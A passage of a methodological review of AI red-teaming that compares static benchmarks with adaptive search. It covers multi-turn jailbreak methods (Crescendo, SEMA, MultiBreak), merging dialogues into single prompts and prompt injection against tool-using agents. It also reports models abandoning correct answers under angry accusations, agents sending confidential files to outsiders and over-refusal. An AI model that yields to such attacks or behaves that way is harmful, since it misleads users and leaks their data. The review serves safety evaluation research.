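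His results concern the worst case, and he says they don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. He also doesn't prove how well the best adaptive tester could do, and he leaves open whether search beats random sampling on less extreme models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also calls the performance of adaptive methods on rare harms the most important open question about its own limits.

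By that paper's calculation, one failed attempt by a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts about whether a harm occurs at a rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. But the 90% figure is invented, and no search of practical size would come near it against triggers scattered by a hash function.

### What agent benchmarks leave out

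*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how many unsafe behaviours remain after a developer has dealt with everything in a safety benchmark. Its method, SafeAudit, applies to AI agents that use tools, for example to send email or make payments.

They first turn each benchmark case into a rule that would prevent the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". For each environment, such as email or travel, they select 7 to 20 rules that together prevent all the benchmark's failures. They then generate new cases and apply the rules one after another, removing each case once the agent handles it safely. The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases still unsafe after the last rule.

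A language model writes the new cases in two steps. It first lists 25 sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, noting where each could go wrong, and then turns each sequence into 20 concrete requests, for a total of 500. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the confidential file to the contractor because that name came first.

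Chen and colleagues tested three agents on three benchmarks, each with four environments. The table shows the average uncovered rate across the four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The average over all 36 combinations is 31%. With the same 500 cases, a method that starts from a fixed list of risk categories averaged 22%, and simply asking a model for unsafe situations averaged 13%. The paper's main claim is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but none of the twelve AgentHarm results reached 20%.

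The uncovered rate is also a share of the cases that one generator wrote, not of all unsafe patterns, as the headline implies. The generator was instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would block, which raises the rate. The procedure for removing cases lowers it. If the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, a case may be removed because the agent happened to get it right once in a dozen attempts.

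The uncovered rate also depends heavily on the agent. In the health environment of Agent-SafetyBench, it was 70% for GPT-4o-mini and 13% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its ability to apply the benchmark's rules to situations the rules don't mention. If so, a high rate may mean the benchmark has gaps, or that the agent is bad at following rules. Llama's rates may be low because it often fails to finish tasks, which could limit the damage it does. It completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks even without the added rules.

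The judge adds some uncertainty because it was correct in about 91.5% of cases in earlier validation. That error rate could account for much of GPT-5's uncovered rate, which ranged from 7% to 13% across five environments. It matters less for the large gaps found with GPT-4o-mini. With a second judge, GPT-4o-mini's uncovered rate was between 44% and 55% in four environments, and SafeAudit still beat the baseline in each.

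Chen and colleagues also varied the number of generated cases from 10 to 100 in two environments. The uncovered rate rose at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as a gradual approach to broader coverage. But a level rate shows only that later cases get past the rules about as often as earlier ones, not whether they involve new kinds of failure. Counting the kinds of failure that appear exactly once, as in the Good-Turing estimate, would be more informative.

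They checked separately whether the failures were new, classifying each by how the error arose, where in the agent's work it occurred and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the failures found differed from everything in the benchmark on at least one of these points.

SafeAudit found these failures with very little adaptation. Its generator doesn't use the agent's results to decide which test cases to write next, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding such feedback in future work. The large gaps in the benchmarks therefore aren't by themselves evidence for adaptive search, since the researchers exposed them by planning cases more systematically in advance.

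## Failures that depend on the course of a dialogue

A customer asks an airline's assistant how many bags she may check in, and it correctly tells her two. She replies that the limit is three. The assistant apologises and agrees with her. A test that stopped after the first answer would have passed the assistant, because the failure appears only once the customer disputes that answer.

To test whether an assistant gives in when a customer wrongly corrects it, testers can write both of the customer's messages in advance. But the second message, "No, it's three," fits only some replies to the first. If the assistant asks which cabin the customer is flying in, the correction makes no sense. If the assistant wrongly answers three, the customer is agreeing with it, and the test no longer measures whether it gives in.

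The number of possible paths also multiplies with each turn. Suppose every reply either answers, refuses or asks a question, and each calls for a different next message from the customer. The conversation could have taken any of 81 paths by her fifth message and any of 19,683 by her tenth, and a script covers only one of them. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) calls this space of paths combinatorially large and notes that static conversations give testers little control over how the user behaves.

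A script can be kept on track by also storing the assistant's earlier replies, so that the target writes only the last one. *One Battle After Another* (2025) points out that this makes for a controlled comparison but leaves out how a model's own replies affect the rest of the conversation. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests assistants that call software functions, supplies correct earlier replies and warns that this can inflate a model's scores in later turns, because the model may copy the replies' style or learn from them which calls to make.

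Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

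Some effects were much larger than the average. The researchers also picked 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Where answers were either right or wrong, a single replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations. These shares are probably too high, because each conversation had already gone badly and got about six chances to improve. But in a check on one model, the edited conversations did better on average than conversations rerun without edits.

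*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real conversations, where models often handled follow-up questions about as well without seeing their earlier replies. Those earlier replies therefore seem to determine the outcome in a minority of dialogues, though someone looking for failures may care mostly about these.

### Learning what to say next

Huang and colleagues compared three ways to write the user's next message. The first uses only prior knowledge, so the messages are the same for every target. The second is offline interaction, or learning from the target's answers to other people's prompts. The third is online interaction, or learning from the target's answers to the tester model's own messages.

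The online method trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 candidate messages for a conversation, a program scored the target's replies, and the training made messages like the successful ones more likely. One version wrote a single message, and another wrote two, with the target's reply in between.

They tried the methods on three tasks:

- **Disputed answers.** The target has answered a question correctly, and the tester tries to make it admit a mistake. The 73 conversations came from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark released in February 2024.
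- **Forgotten preferences.** The user has mentioned something like a dietary restriction, and the tester tries to get a reply that ignores it. The researchers selected 20 conversations from another benchmark, MultiChallenge.
- **Jailbreaking.** The tester tries to make the target produce one of 574 harmful statements, with no earlier conversation.

The targets were five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all now fairly old. The table shows each method's success rate, averaged over the five.

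| Method | Disputed answers | Forgotten preferences | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored benchmark cases | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Tester model without training | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Online, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The paper's headline figures for online methods are 45%, 19% and 77%. These are slightly higher than some of the averages here because they come from whichever online version did better against each target.

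The online method needed a few thousand queries to the target for each task. The offline method needed 10 to 100 times as many, because its tester model learned from each target's answers in 140,000 real conversations. However, the same tester model served all three tasks, so those queries can be shared across tasks. Huang and colleagues think the offline method could become competitive for someone with more than 100 behaviours to test. The stored cases needed far fewer queries than either method, with 73 conversations for one task and 20 for another.

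The paper's statement that static cases found few or no failures is true of disputed answers. On forgotten preferences, however, the static cases did better than the search on average and for three of the five targets. The search did better only against the two largest models, where the static cases succeeded once in 20 attempts. With so few conversations, neither method has a clear lead on this task.

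The jailbreaking result is strong evidence for search but provides no evidence about dialogue. The tester model started without any earlier conversation, so the version that wrote one message was sending an ordinary single prompt. Letting it write a second message cut the success rate by more than half. Huang and colleagues suggest that it is harder during training to determine which message led to success when there are several, and that the tester model may start out inclined towards direct requests.

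### How the older benchmark stopped finding failures

The stored disputes worked on 15 of the 73 questions against Mistral 7B. They worked once against the largest Qwen3 model tested, and never against the two smaller ones or Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues call the benchmark saturated because models released within about a year of it scored almost perfectly.

By the formula for a clean run, 73 passes put the failure rate below about 4%, but the search made Qwen3 8B admit a mistake on 51.6% of the same questions. Both figures can be right because the messages were different. Most of the stored messages were mild, such as "Really? I heard it was something else." Blunt accusations, which the search found, worked much better. The newer models had learned to resist polite doubt but still gave in to angry accusations, and the benchmark could not detect this weakness.

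The experiment doesn't show why the stored disputes stopped working. Developers may have trained on the published cases or on similar conversations, or the newer models may be better at keeping to a correct answer when the user disputes it politely.

The search had some advantages of its own. It was trained on the same 73 conversations used to score it, though a tester model trained on only one of them still succeeded about 30% of the time across the whole set against Mistral. The scoring program also checked for phrases such as "I made a mistake", so it could have counted replies in which the target apologised and then repeated the correct answer. In the published examples, at least, the targets did abandon their original answers. One changed the winner of a tennis title from Novak Djokovic to Alexander Zverev.

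### A template with a slot for the target's answer

The search usually settled on one pattern for each target. Every message to Qwen3 8B quoted an answer back to the model, called it wrong and demanded that the model acknowledge its mistake. The messages to Llama 3.1 8B told the model it was wrong without quoting anything. The messages to Mistral stated a different answer as if it were a fact.

Testers can write any of these patterns as a template. For the airline, it might be "You just said [answer]. That's wrong!", with a program inserting the assistant's own answer during the conversation. The message then fits whether the assistant said two bags or three. It still doesn't fit if the assistant asked a question instead of answering, but the program can detect this and exclude the conversation from the results.

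The two-message search against Qwen3 8B also settled on a fixed pattern. The second message quoted the model's original answer and its reply to the first challenge, then accused the model of contradicting itself. A template with slots for those two quotes would produce the same message.

The testers needed thousands of live queries to discover the pattern, but they can check another model for it with 73 short conversations. How much they would learn depends on the model. When Huang and colleagues tried their tester models on targets from other families, the one trained against Llama transferred best and the one trained against Mistral transferred worst. A new assistant might pass tests for all three patterns and still fail on a fourth.

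An ordinary simulated customer might not find these failures either. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users are often wordier and more polite than real ones, while the most effective messages here were rude. In *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents, three of four agents scored higher when the simulated user was always clear and correct. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.580 to 0.656. Real users stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row on the same issue in only 0.72% of 13,530 observed sessions.

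### Guided and unguided drivers

Testers can instead tell the simulated user to be difficult. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) used this method to test a car manufacturer's prototype, which plans routes, finds places to stop and controls vehicle settings. They ran the prototype with six language models and tested each version in twelve four-hour runs, six with guided drivers and six with unguided ones.

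Both kinds of driver were language models that read the assistant's replies. The guided driver also had five strategies, each meant to cause a particular type of failure. It could change the subject and come back, make an ambiguous request, add constraints gradually, ask for something unsafe, or request a trip with at least three stops and little time. A judge checked every exchange. Once a strategy had produced its failure, the program dropped that strategy and moved on to the others.

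| | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations completed | 2,895 | 5,655 |
| Conversations that failed | 82.7% | 19.2% |
| Unique failing conversations | 2,394 | 1,084 |
| Conversations with poor planning | 62.3% | 0.6% |
| Failure clusters reached | 96.9% | 99.0% |

Guidance produced 2.2 times as many unique failing conversations in the same time, and 4.3 times as many per conversation. But when a program sorted the failures into clusters, those found by the unguided drivers covered slightly more clusters, so guidance did not increase variety by that measure.

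The measure is too crude to settle the question, because the program found only two to four poorly separated clusters for each model, and almost any few hundred failures would have reached them all. The types of failure differed more clearly. Poor planning was about a hundred times as common with guided drivers, which is unsurprising because one of their strategies was to ask for difficult plans. But the unguided drivers also found this weakness, in about 34 of 5,655 conversations (0.6%).

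The guided drivers therefore mainly increased how often failures the researchers had already listed occurred. That is useful to a developer who needs many examples, but it isn't evidence that guidance finds failures nobody thought of. Some of the increase may also come from the scoring. A conversation's score depended partly on how many of the driver's requests the assistant completed, so a driver who made more requests made a low score more likely. The two arms also differed in the drivers' personalities and the maximum number of turns.

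About three-quarters of the failures in the unguided runs came in the early turns, which suggests that most failures an ordinary driver encounters don't require a long conversation. With guided drivers, failures were spread more evenly over the conversation.

### Scripts that ignore the replies

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, found that dialogue attacks scripted in advance did better than attacks in which the tester reacts to each reply. Their tester model writes all its messages before the target has answered any of them, and a program sends them in order. If dialogue attacks worked because the tester reacts, the scripted ones should have done worse.

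With one attempt per request, these scripts drew a harmful answer to 80.1% of the requests in AdvBench, averaged over three targets. Crescendo, the best of the interactive methods, averaged 39.9%. That comparison is unfair to Crescendo, because it held its conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and the other two targets received recordings of its messages. But the scripts also did better than Crescendo on GPT-4.1-mini alone, with 83.3% against 48.5%. On HarmBench, whose requests the tester model had not trained on, the scripts' rate was 79.8%, against 47.8% for Crescendo.

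The scripts still drew on feedback, because during training a program ran the tester model's scripts against Llama 3.1 8B and rewarded the ones that worked. The interactive methods had no such training and relied on general-purpose models following written strategies. The experiment shows that a tester that has adapted enough between dialogues, as *SEMA*'s did, can succeed without adapting within them.

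Feng and colleagues argue that reading the replies can hinder a tester. A target may deflect a harmful request with a harmless remark, and a tester who follows up on that remark ends up in a harmless conversation. Against GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant model in their main experiments, one interactive method avoided a refusal on 88.3% of the AdvBench requests but, according to a stricter judge, got a harmful answer on only 6.5%.

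The scripts' lead was smaller against this model. On HarmBench, one judge scored both *SEMA* and Crescendo at 15.1%, and another scored *SEMA* at 39.0% and Crescendo at 35.2%. Crescendo's messages were again written for GPT-4.1-mini, so a live version might have scored higher than *SEMA*.

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also got good results from scripts. They built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted dialogues, each two to six turns long. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the scripts succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 49.9% and 38.0% for two interactive methods limited to one attempt, fewer than they normally use. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.1%, 30.1% and 41.2%. The comparison again favored the scripts, because Song and colleagues had kept only those that worked on most of the models they were tried on.

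### Whether the turns themselves matter

A script that doesn't adapt to the target's replies may still depend on having several turns. Feng and colleagues trained tester models to write scripts of at most 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 turns. Success against a small target increased as the limit rose to seven turns, then fell at ten. The total length of the messages followed the same pattern, so part of the benefit may have come from sending more text.

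Song and colleagues compared single prompts with six-turn dialogues in the categories of harm where single prompts succeeded least often. The dialogues raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. However, a different model had written the single prompts, and the dialogues had already been selected for success. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-prompt rates would exaggerate the gap further.

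A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of these problems. Song and colleagues sent 50 new harmful requests unchanged, then had their tester models turn them into dialogues.

| Target | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The shorter dialogues gained 3 to 13 points, and lengthening them did not consistently increase the gain. These gains are uncertain, since 8% of 50 requests is only four. The single prompts were also plain requests, so some of the difference may come from the rewording.

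In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 dialogues in which professional testers had obtained harmful answers and merged the user's messages from each into a single prompt, using three fixed formats. They then compared the results with the original dialogues.

| Target | Original dialogue | One prompt, by format | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
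| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

In the last column, which the paper emphasises, the merged prompts beat the dialogues against every target, but the single prompt had three attempts and the dialogue had one. When each format was counted separately, merging raised the success rate in six of the twelve cases and lowered it in the other six, with changes ranging from −7.8 to +14.3 points. Merging the messages made little difference on average, which is still striking for attacks that people had developed over many turns.

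Some of the effect was lost. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers with the maximum harm score fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, depending on the format. Certain tactics, such as building on a refusal the target has just given, also seemed to need real turns.

Ha and colleagues started from finished attacks, which testers had written while reading a model's replies. The experiment therefore shows that many successful dialogues can each be stored as a single prompt, but not that the testers could have found them without a live conversation.

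### Which failures need a live conversation

When a live search makes the airline's assistant fail, the testers can find out how much of the conversation they need to keep to reproduce the failure. They can first merge the customer's messages into one prompt and run it 20 times. If the assistant doesn't fail, they can send the same messages one by one, whatever it replies, also 20 times. If that doesn't reproduce the failure either, they can add slots to the script for the assistant's own answers, and return to a simulated customer only if this fails too. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, there is still a 12% chance that 20 runs will miss it.

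The first step would exclude many jailbreaks. The most successful online method in Huang and colleagues' study used a single message, and in about half of Ha and colleagues' comparisons, merging the turns did not make the jailbreak less successful. A dialogue is one way to find the wording that triggers these failures, and a stored prompt can then test for them.

Testing for memory failures usually requires a script of several messages, because the target has to lose track of something the user said earlier. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user mentioned a shellfish allergy. The tester model then asked about trends in sustainable seafood farming, followed by easy seafood dishes, and Qwen3 8B recommended garlic butter shrimp. Neither question refers to anything the model said, so a tester could store both in a fixed script. Merging them with the first message would put the allergy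 beside the request for dishes and probably make the test too easy.

A template in which the customer disputes the assistant's answer needs a slot, because the customer has to contradict what the assistant said. The tester still knows in advance what kind of message comes next.

A test needs live interaction when the assistant's reply changes what the customer should do next. If the assistant asks for confirmation, the customer has to give it before any booking can change. If the assistant offers an alternative that breaks another rule, the failure occurs only if the customer accepts. No single script covers these cases, which helps explain why swapping recorded messages between models changed so many verdicts in *TurnFlow*.

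Test designers can still specify some of this in advance. For that benchmark, Chen and colleagues wrote the user's aims for each stage and a fixed set of rules for reacting. One language model classifies what the target's reply did, the rules determine the user's next action, such as supplying a missing fact or correcting an error, and another model call puts that action into words. Two assistants whose replies have the same effect should therefore get the same next action, even if their wording differs. Nine models passed between 43% and 60% of the 490 scenarios. Human reviewers checked 100 of the scenarios and judged 87 sound in every respect, so about one in eight may fail a model for the wrong reason or pass one that should fail.

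## Whether feedback explains the extra failures that search finds

Suppose the airline replays 1,000 stored requests and finds 20 failures, then runs an adaptive search of 1,000 tests and finds 100. The search learned from its results, but other differences could explain the 80 extra failures. The model that wrote its tests may write harder requests than the people who wrote the stored ones. The search may have made several attempts at each goal, while the replay made one. The judge may also have made more mistakes on the unusual answers the search drew out.

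The airline needs to know which explanation is right. If a better writer made the difference, the airline could have that writer produce a better file in advance and keep the advantages of a fixed test.

### CART against static replay

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared the two methods using CART, their adaptive testing system. The seven targets were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Newer models have since overtaken several of these. Both methods used the same three collections of stored cases.

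| Collection | Stored cases | Contents | Rounds per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 76 | Known attacks and risks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems | 1,000 |
| JAH | 760 | Harmful requests and tasks from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AgentHarm | 1,000 |
| Agentic | 3,254 | Tasks for agents with simulated tools, many with malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads | 3,200 |

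In the replay, a program sent each stored prompt to the target unchanged. In the search, the program chose a category of risk and one of 12 strategies, sometimes picked a stored case as a starting point, and had Claude write a new prompt. Claude had access to earlier prompts, excerpts from the target's answers and the judge's reasons. Gemini was the judge for both methods.

The search had a higher failure rate than the replay for every target that had a replay result. On the Frontier cases, the gap was largest for DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, where replay had found almost nothing. On JAH, the search raised GLM's failure rate by 15 percentage points, while Grok's rose only moderately because replay had already exposed much of its weakness. The gap was widest on the Agentic cases, where replay found almost no failures and the search found many in every target.

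This comparison keeps the target, the judge and the pool of cases the same, but feedback is only one of several things that change. The search also uses a language model to write its prompts, has a list of strategies, and must make each prompt differ from recent ones in at least three ways. It can run tests without using the stored cases. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, only 4 of 41 tests used a stored case.

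The search also covers failures that the stored prompts can hardly expose. A stored harmful request can show that a model complies too readily, but not that it refuses too much. On JAH, some of the highest failure rates were for refusing harmless requests, inventing facts and making unfounded claims about the model's own origins, while jailbreaks had one of the lowest.

For three capabilities on JAH, Zhang and colleagues give average risk scores under both methods for all seven targets. The search scored higher in 13 of these 21 comparisons and lower in the other 8. This is only a rough check because the prompts may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that part of the search's overall lead came from testing more kinds of behaviour.

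One of the published Agentic examples shows how much the way a prompt is written can matter. The stored prompt describes a tool from an unverified source that would secretly run a cryptocurrency miner, and it includes a warning not to act on untrusted content. The agent refuses. In the new version, a user asks for a summary of a supplier's file that contains an instruction to register an outside connector, and the agent registers it. A competent writer could have removed the warning and hidden the instruction without seeing any test results.

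### Forty-nine pairs of tester model and judge

Zhang and colleagues also tested all 49 combinations of the seven models as tester and judge. The target was always Kimi, and the starting cases came from the Frontier collection. Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% in the searches. In replay, it ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the judge, or at most about four failures among the 76 cases.

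All 49 searches used feedback, so its presence or absence can't explain the differences between them. With Claude as tester model and Gemini as judge, the pair used in the main experiments, 9.7% of the search's tests exposed a failure, compared with 4.1% for replay with the same judge. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 and keeping Gemini as judge raised the search's rate to 77.0%. Changing the tester model therefore had a much larger effect than switching from replay to search. GPT-5.5 may be better at using feedback as well as at writing tests, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

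The researchers divided the variation in the 49 rates into three parts. Differences between the tester models' averages accounted for 73.9%, and differences between the judges' averages for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairs of tester and judge having higher or lower rates than those averages would predict. Each pair had only one run, so this last part includes chance variation.

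Most of the tester models' share comes from GPT-5.5, whose searches averaged 57.8%, while the other six models' averages ranged from 12.7% to 25.8%. Without GPT-5.5's seven runs, the published rates give 40% for the tester model, 22% for the judge and 38% for the pairing and chance. The tester model still matters most, but the claim that the judge matters very little depends on including GPT-5.5.

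Even with GPT-5.5, searches had a failure rate of 27.7% when Claude judged them and 77.0% when Gemini did. Gemini may have been more willing to call an answer a failure, or its verdicts may have led the search to tests that produced more failures. Having both judges score the same saved conversations would show how much of the gap came from strictness. The replay control gave every judge the same answers, but nearly all of them were safe, so the judges had little to disagree about.

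Zhang and colleagues checked one of the 49 runs in more detail. Kimi had been the tester, target and judge in that run, and each of the six other models reviewed all 282 cases. They agreed with Kimi's pass-or-fail verdict in 98.9% of the 1,692 reviews and accepted its whole judgement, including the reasoning and scores, in 97.5%. For cases about whether the target had admitted uncertainty, they accepted the whole judgement in 89.7% of reviews. Most tests in the main Frontier searches fell in this category and one other.

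This agreement provides only limited reassurance. Under the published instructions, the reviewer sees the original verdict before giving its own, which may influence its decision. The check covered a run with a 17.5% failure rate, not one of GPT-5.5's searches, where the choice of judge seemed to matter most. No people labelled the cases, so the models may share the same mistakes.

### A search with its feedback switched off

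To measure what feedback adds, Zhang and colleagues would have to run CART again without it. The same tester model would write 1,000 prompts using the same cases, strategies and rule about variety. It could see its own earlier prompts but not the target's answers or the judge's verdicts, and the program would choose categories on a fixed schedule. Any difference from the full search, beyond chance, would be due to feedback.

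They haven't published such a run. They acknowledge that their results don't isolate what each part of CART contributes, and they recommend comparing CART with randomly expanded test sets at the same budget. They do show that feedback changes what CART tests. In one run of 99 rounds, CART found its first weakness in round 13, and two-thirds of the tests from then on went to the two weakest categories. But the first 12 rounds used simple prompts and the later ones used more forceful strategies, so the later failures could be due to the change in categories or the change in strategies.

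Other researchers have come closer to running the missing control. In the three experiments in the table, they removed the feedback and kept the tester model and the budget roughly the same. The first two, on meeting assistants and on encouragement of self-harm, were described earlier.

| Experiment | Measure | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khairy and colleagues | Questions that exposed a failure | 4.5% | 7.1% |
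| Skapars and Manino | Mean score of the best result | 51.0% | 66.2% |
| *CoER* | Attacks that succeeded | 29.6% | 38.8% |

The third experiment, *CoER* (2026), tested whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. A trained tester model had at most three attempts, and each version of the experiment produced 1,187 results. In all three experiments, feedback raised the result by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. This gain is real but much smaller than the eightfold difference between two tester models in CART.

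*CoER* also includes a version in which the tester model received the history of other tasks instead of the current one. The success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when all feedback was removed. Most of the benefit apparently didn't depend on learning about the current task. The tester model may have learned something general from the other histories, or it may have worked worse with no feedback because it was used to having that kind of input. With about 1,200 results per version and one random seed, the 2.8-point gap could also be partly chance.

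*SIR* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, compares ten rounds with feedback against ten without. The paper reports that learning from failed attempts raised the success rate, but so did the way the system composed its tests before it had any feedback.

Outside attack testing, *ProEval* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write reasoning and mathematics problems for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds each. In mathematics, a search guided by earlier results found its first failure within eight problems, while random generation took between 11 and 27. However, the model that writes a harder problem may also get the reference answer wrong, in which case the test would count a correct answer as a failure.

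Feedback can also help without a tester model. The method Kher and colleagues used only chooses which stored prompt to run again. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, it needed less than half as many outputs as sampling every prompt equally to reach an equally precise estimate. But the experiment did not measure how many failures the method found.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) separates the choice of where to resume a conversation from the choice of what the simulated user writes next. Its method restarts saved conversations at important points instead of running each one from the beginning. This alone found more errors for the same amount of text, but it was worse than full conversations at finding failures in new tasks. When the simulated user was also told to try something different, the method found more errors across more tasks.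 Choosing where to resume mainly made testing more efficient, and the new messages led to the additional failures.

### More attempts and more lenient judges

CART reports the share of individual tests that fail, and running more tests doesn't raise that share by itself. Many jailbreak studies instead count a harmful request as a success if any attempt at it works, so their success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts.

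In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. For the first figure, a request effectively counted as a success if any of 392 outputs was harmful. The second figure was based on one output per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per output has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 outputs, so the gap doesn't show that the first method was better.

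They then tried plain repetition on Llama 2 7B, an old model that had been among the safest in an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks. They sent 160 requests unchanged, sampled 50 highly random answers to each, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, but a new method should still have to beat plain repetition before anyone credits its design.

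More attempts may also be a better use of computing power than improving prompts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one step of improving a prompt can take up to about a hundred times as much computation as drawing one more output. Drawing more outputs, with total computation fixed, more than doubled the measured harm. It also changed how the models ranked in resistance to the attacks.

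The judge can inflate a method's apparent success in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of all attempts, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers, so it reports a failure rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers, so it reports 60%. The same can happen when two methods are applied to one system, because some attacks produce strange answers that judges mistake for harmful ones.

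*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for five published methods of attacking a model over several turns, testing each on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the original setting, each method followed its own published rules and had up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, every method had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and none could start again. The paper also compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if three judges all agreed. The table shows success rates against GPT-4o.

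| Method | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

CoA fell from first to third, and Crescendo rose from fourth to first. The smaller budget cut ActorBreaker's success rate by more than half. FITD lost most of its success when two other judges had to agree. GPT-4o is an old target, but the smaller budget also cut CoA's rate on GPT-5, from 81.1% to 45.9%.

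Zhang, Wei and colleagues kept the budget and judges fixed and replaced one part of Crescendo at a time with the corresponding part from another method. Changing the part that writes the prompts had the largest effect. Changing how the method revises a failed prompt, or how it decides whether to continue, retry or start again, had a moderate effect. This agrees with CART's finding about tester models, but it isn't evidence against feedback, because the two methods with the best prompt-writing parts, Crescendo and XTeaming, already use feedback within the dialogue. Both write each message after reading the target's replies. The researchers also started from one method and changed its parts in a fixed order, so a different starting point might have given different results.

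They also tested whether a method needs a list of different strategies. XTeaming's writer used a new strategy in each run, while Crescendo's kept the same strategy and relied on randomness to vary its messages. Crescendo's succeeded sooner, but after up to 15 runs their success rates were about the same, so repeated attempts by a good writer worked about as well as a planned set of strategies.

### How much separate runs differ

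Two runs of the same search can give very different results. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini with a search that saves promising situations and returns to them later. It compared two versions of the search, which differed in how the program decided that two situations were the same. Each version was run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Each run produced between 0 and 16 alerts. One version averaged 1.8 alerts with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the other averaged 4.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0.

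The second version's alert count is more than twice the first's, but the gap of 2.8 is only about one standard error. With this much variation, detecting such a gap reliably would take about 40 runs of each version. Alert counts are also a poor measure of success, because 70% to 90% of the alerts in the study were false alarms.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the average settled after three or four runs, though they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. The average probably hadn't settled even here, because one run of the better version produced 16 of its 23 alerts. That run happened to be the first. If it had been the last, the average would have been 1.75 after four runs and 4.6 after the fifth.

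The same run also affects their reported finding that giving the search extra rewards for dangerous behaviour cut its alerts by 94%, from 16 to 1. They tested this with only one random seed, the one that had produced 16 alerts without the extra rewards. The search without those rewards averaged 4.6 alerts, so much of the drop may have occurred because the starting count was unusually high.

Test results vary somewhat between repeated runs even without adaptive search. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests models that build websites, the same model attempted the same 980 tasks twice with its randomness setting at zero. On 113 of them, or 11.5%, it passed once and failed once. An adaptive search can magnify such differences, because a different verdict early in the search may change which tests it tries next.

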